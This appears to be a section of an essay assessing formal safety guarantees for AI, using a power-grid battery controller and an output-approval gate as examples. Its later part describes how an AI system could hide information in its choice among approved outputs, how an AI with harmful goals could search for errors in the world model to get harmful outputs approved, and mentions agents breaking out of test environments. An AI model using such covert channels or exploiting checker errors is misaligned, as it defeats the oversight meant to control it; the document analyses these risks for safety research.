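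Developers of frontier models relied mostly on testing when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024. In November 2026, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release among the gaps that regulation should fill (*Guardrails for growth*). It also noted recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments.

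None of the tools described so far can prove how a frontier language model will behave in general. A formal certificate in a developer's safety document could therefore cover only a component, such as the software that confines an agent. A particular document may not contain even that. A reader can check by looking for a precise theorem, the assumptions behind it and a proof that someone else can run through a checker. Test results, however extensive, belong at the lower verifier levels.

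### A narrow claim: a controller for a power grid

Suppose a national grid runs at 50 Hz, and automatic switches start to disconnect customers at 48.8 Hz. An AI system proposes a controller for a large group of batteries. When a power station fails, the batteries replace its output at a steadily rising rate over five seconds. Until they have caught up, the remaining generators supply the difference from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If the lost power is P gigawatts and the rotating generators store E gigawatt-seconds of energy, then, ignoring smaller effects,

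fall in frequency = 62.5 × P/E hertz.

With E at 150, losing a 1.8 GW station lowers the frequency by 0.75 Hz. A loss of 2.88 GW lowers it by 1.2 Hz, which is the limit. If 1.8 GW is the largest loss that actually occurs, the rule d ≤ τ < m becomes 1.8 ≤ τ < 2.88, so a proof that covers losses of up to 2.2 GW would be useful.

The proof can become uninformative in two ways. A very cautious engineer might require the model to include losses of up to 3.5 GW. No controller that takes five seconds to respond can pass, so the verifier raises an alarm for good and bad designs alike. If the engineer instead wants a quick proof and includes losses of only up to 1.2 GW, the proof succeeds, but the model leaves out the failure of the largest station.

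A reviewer should first check that the proof covers the controller's deployed code, the batteries' real response time, and any monitor and backup controller. If the controller is a neural network, a direct proof may be impractical. Ammann's thesis suggests training a second network as a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, which is much easier to check than to find. The solver's tolerance then matters too, especially near the equilibrium.

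If one fault also disconnects a second station of 1.3 GW, the loss rises from 1.8 GW to 3.1 GW and the frequency falls too far. From ten years of records without a loss above 2.2 GW, the engineer can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that such losses happen at most about once every three years, so they also need to know which stations share equipment that could fail. The margin also shrinks when fewer generators are rotating, for example on a windy night. With E at 100, the limit is 1.92 GW, so the proof for 2.2 GW no longer applies. The operator can monitor E and start more generators before it gets too low.

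These figures describe accidents. An attacker who controls thousands of car chargers could switch them on together and choose the size and timing of the disturbance, so past records would not bound it. Limiting how many chargers one company's system can switch at once would provide a bound.

The controller could also change the conditions. If it only commands batteries, its influence is limited, but if it also trades electricity, it can affect which power stations run and so change both P and E. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar effect on roads, where people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles after getting used to them. A tolerance measured before deployment may therefore be too small afterwards.

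The specification needs to limit line loads and disconnections as well as frequency. An overloaded power line can black out a city while the frequency stays normal, and a controller that can disconnect customers could satisfy a frequency limit by cutting off a town whenever a station fails. Frequency, line loads and disconnections are all measurable, so a reviewer who has checked them could reasonably accept the claim for the stated range of conditions, as long as a monitor detects when the grid leaves that range and a tested backup can take over.

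### A broad claim: "this system will not cause catastrophic harm"

Suppose a developer makes this claim about a general-purpose AI system. A proof about the network's overall behaviour is infeasible, so the developer would have to prove a property of the gate instead, namely that no output leaves the system without approval. That is a realistic theorem about software if the gate controls every channel.

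Even approved outputs can carry hidden information. If 1,024 programs would pass the check, the AI system's choice among them can encode ten bits, and 1,000 such choices can encode 10,000. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the approved solution is the only one. The AI system can then only answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit each time, though 1,000 requests could still convey 1,000 bits. Many useful tasks also have more than one good solution, so Ammann's fallback is to limit how much information the choice can carry.

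Defining what approval should mean is much harder. The tolerance for the grid was in gigawatts, but catastrophic harm has no comparable unit, and much of it would depend on what people do with the outputs. If the world model includes every action people are physically capable of, somebody could use almost any program or piece of scientific advice in a dangerous plan, so the gate has to refuse nearly everything. If it includes only what people have done before, it omits new kinds of misuse, which are a large part of what the claim is about. The grid had a usable range between these two errors, but nobody has shown that one exists here, because neither the largest real deviation nor the margin has been defined.

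A claim about a single danger is easier to assess. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both doubt that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless. Dickson thinks predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that a virus cannot infect anyone if none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, so it is enough to check for that by modelling how each one interacts with each protein on the cell's surface.

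This answers the objection about computing power well, because it replaces modeling a whole body with many small calculations. It does not answer Hatfield-Dodds's point that much of human biology is still unknown, because the check has to include every relevant surface protein and must not underestimate any interaction. It also covers only infection, so a sequence that encodes a poison could pass.

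Allowing for errors in the calculations would increase false alarms. Ammann acknowledges that the test would rule out some helpful gene therapies and that testing for binding alone would also flag useful drugs. Suppose customers order a million harmless sequences and ten dangerous ones each year. If the check catches all ten and flags 20% of the harmless ones, staff have to investigate 200,000 false alarms to find the ten dangerous ones. A stricter criterion for raising an alarm would reduce their work but might miss some of the ten.

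An intelligent adversary makes any error in the world model much more serious. Suppose that one approved output in a million is harmful because of such an error. A random sample of 1,000 approved outputs would have a 0.1% chance of including a harmful one. Someone who can examine a million candidates and recognise a harmful one has a 63% chance of finding one. The AI system could do the same if it has harmful goals, or if its training rewards something that the error makes easier. The (1 − ε)ⁿ formula helps only if its ε already allows for such a search. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so a model that was adequate at first may stop being adequate.

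Ammann does not defend the broad claim. In the reply to critics, Ammann says the framework does not promise complete safety, is a poor fit for chatbots, and is not meant for AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles. Ammann recommends many separate applications, such as verified software, protected power grids and DNA screening.

A developer could combine several such guarantees, but they would cover only the routes to harm that somebody had listed. The chance that all the safeguards fail together also depends on whether their failures are independent. If two safeguards each fail independently once in 1,000 attempts, both fail once in a million. If both rely on the same mistaken world model, one error can make both fail, and the combined failure rate may be as high as one in 1,000.
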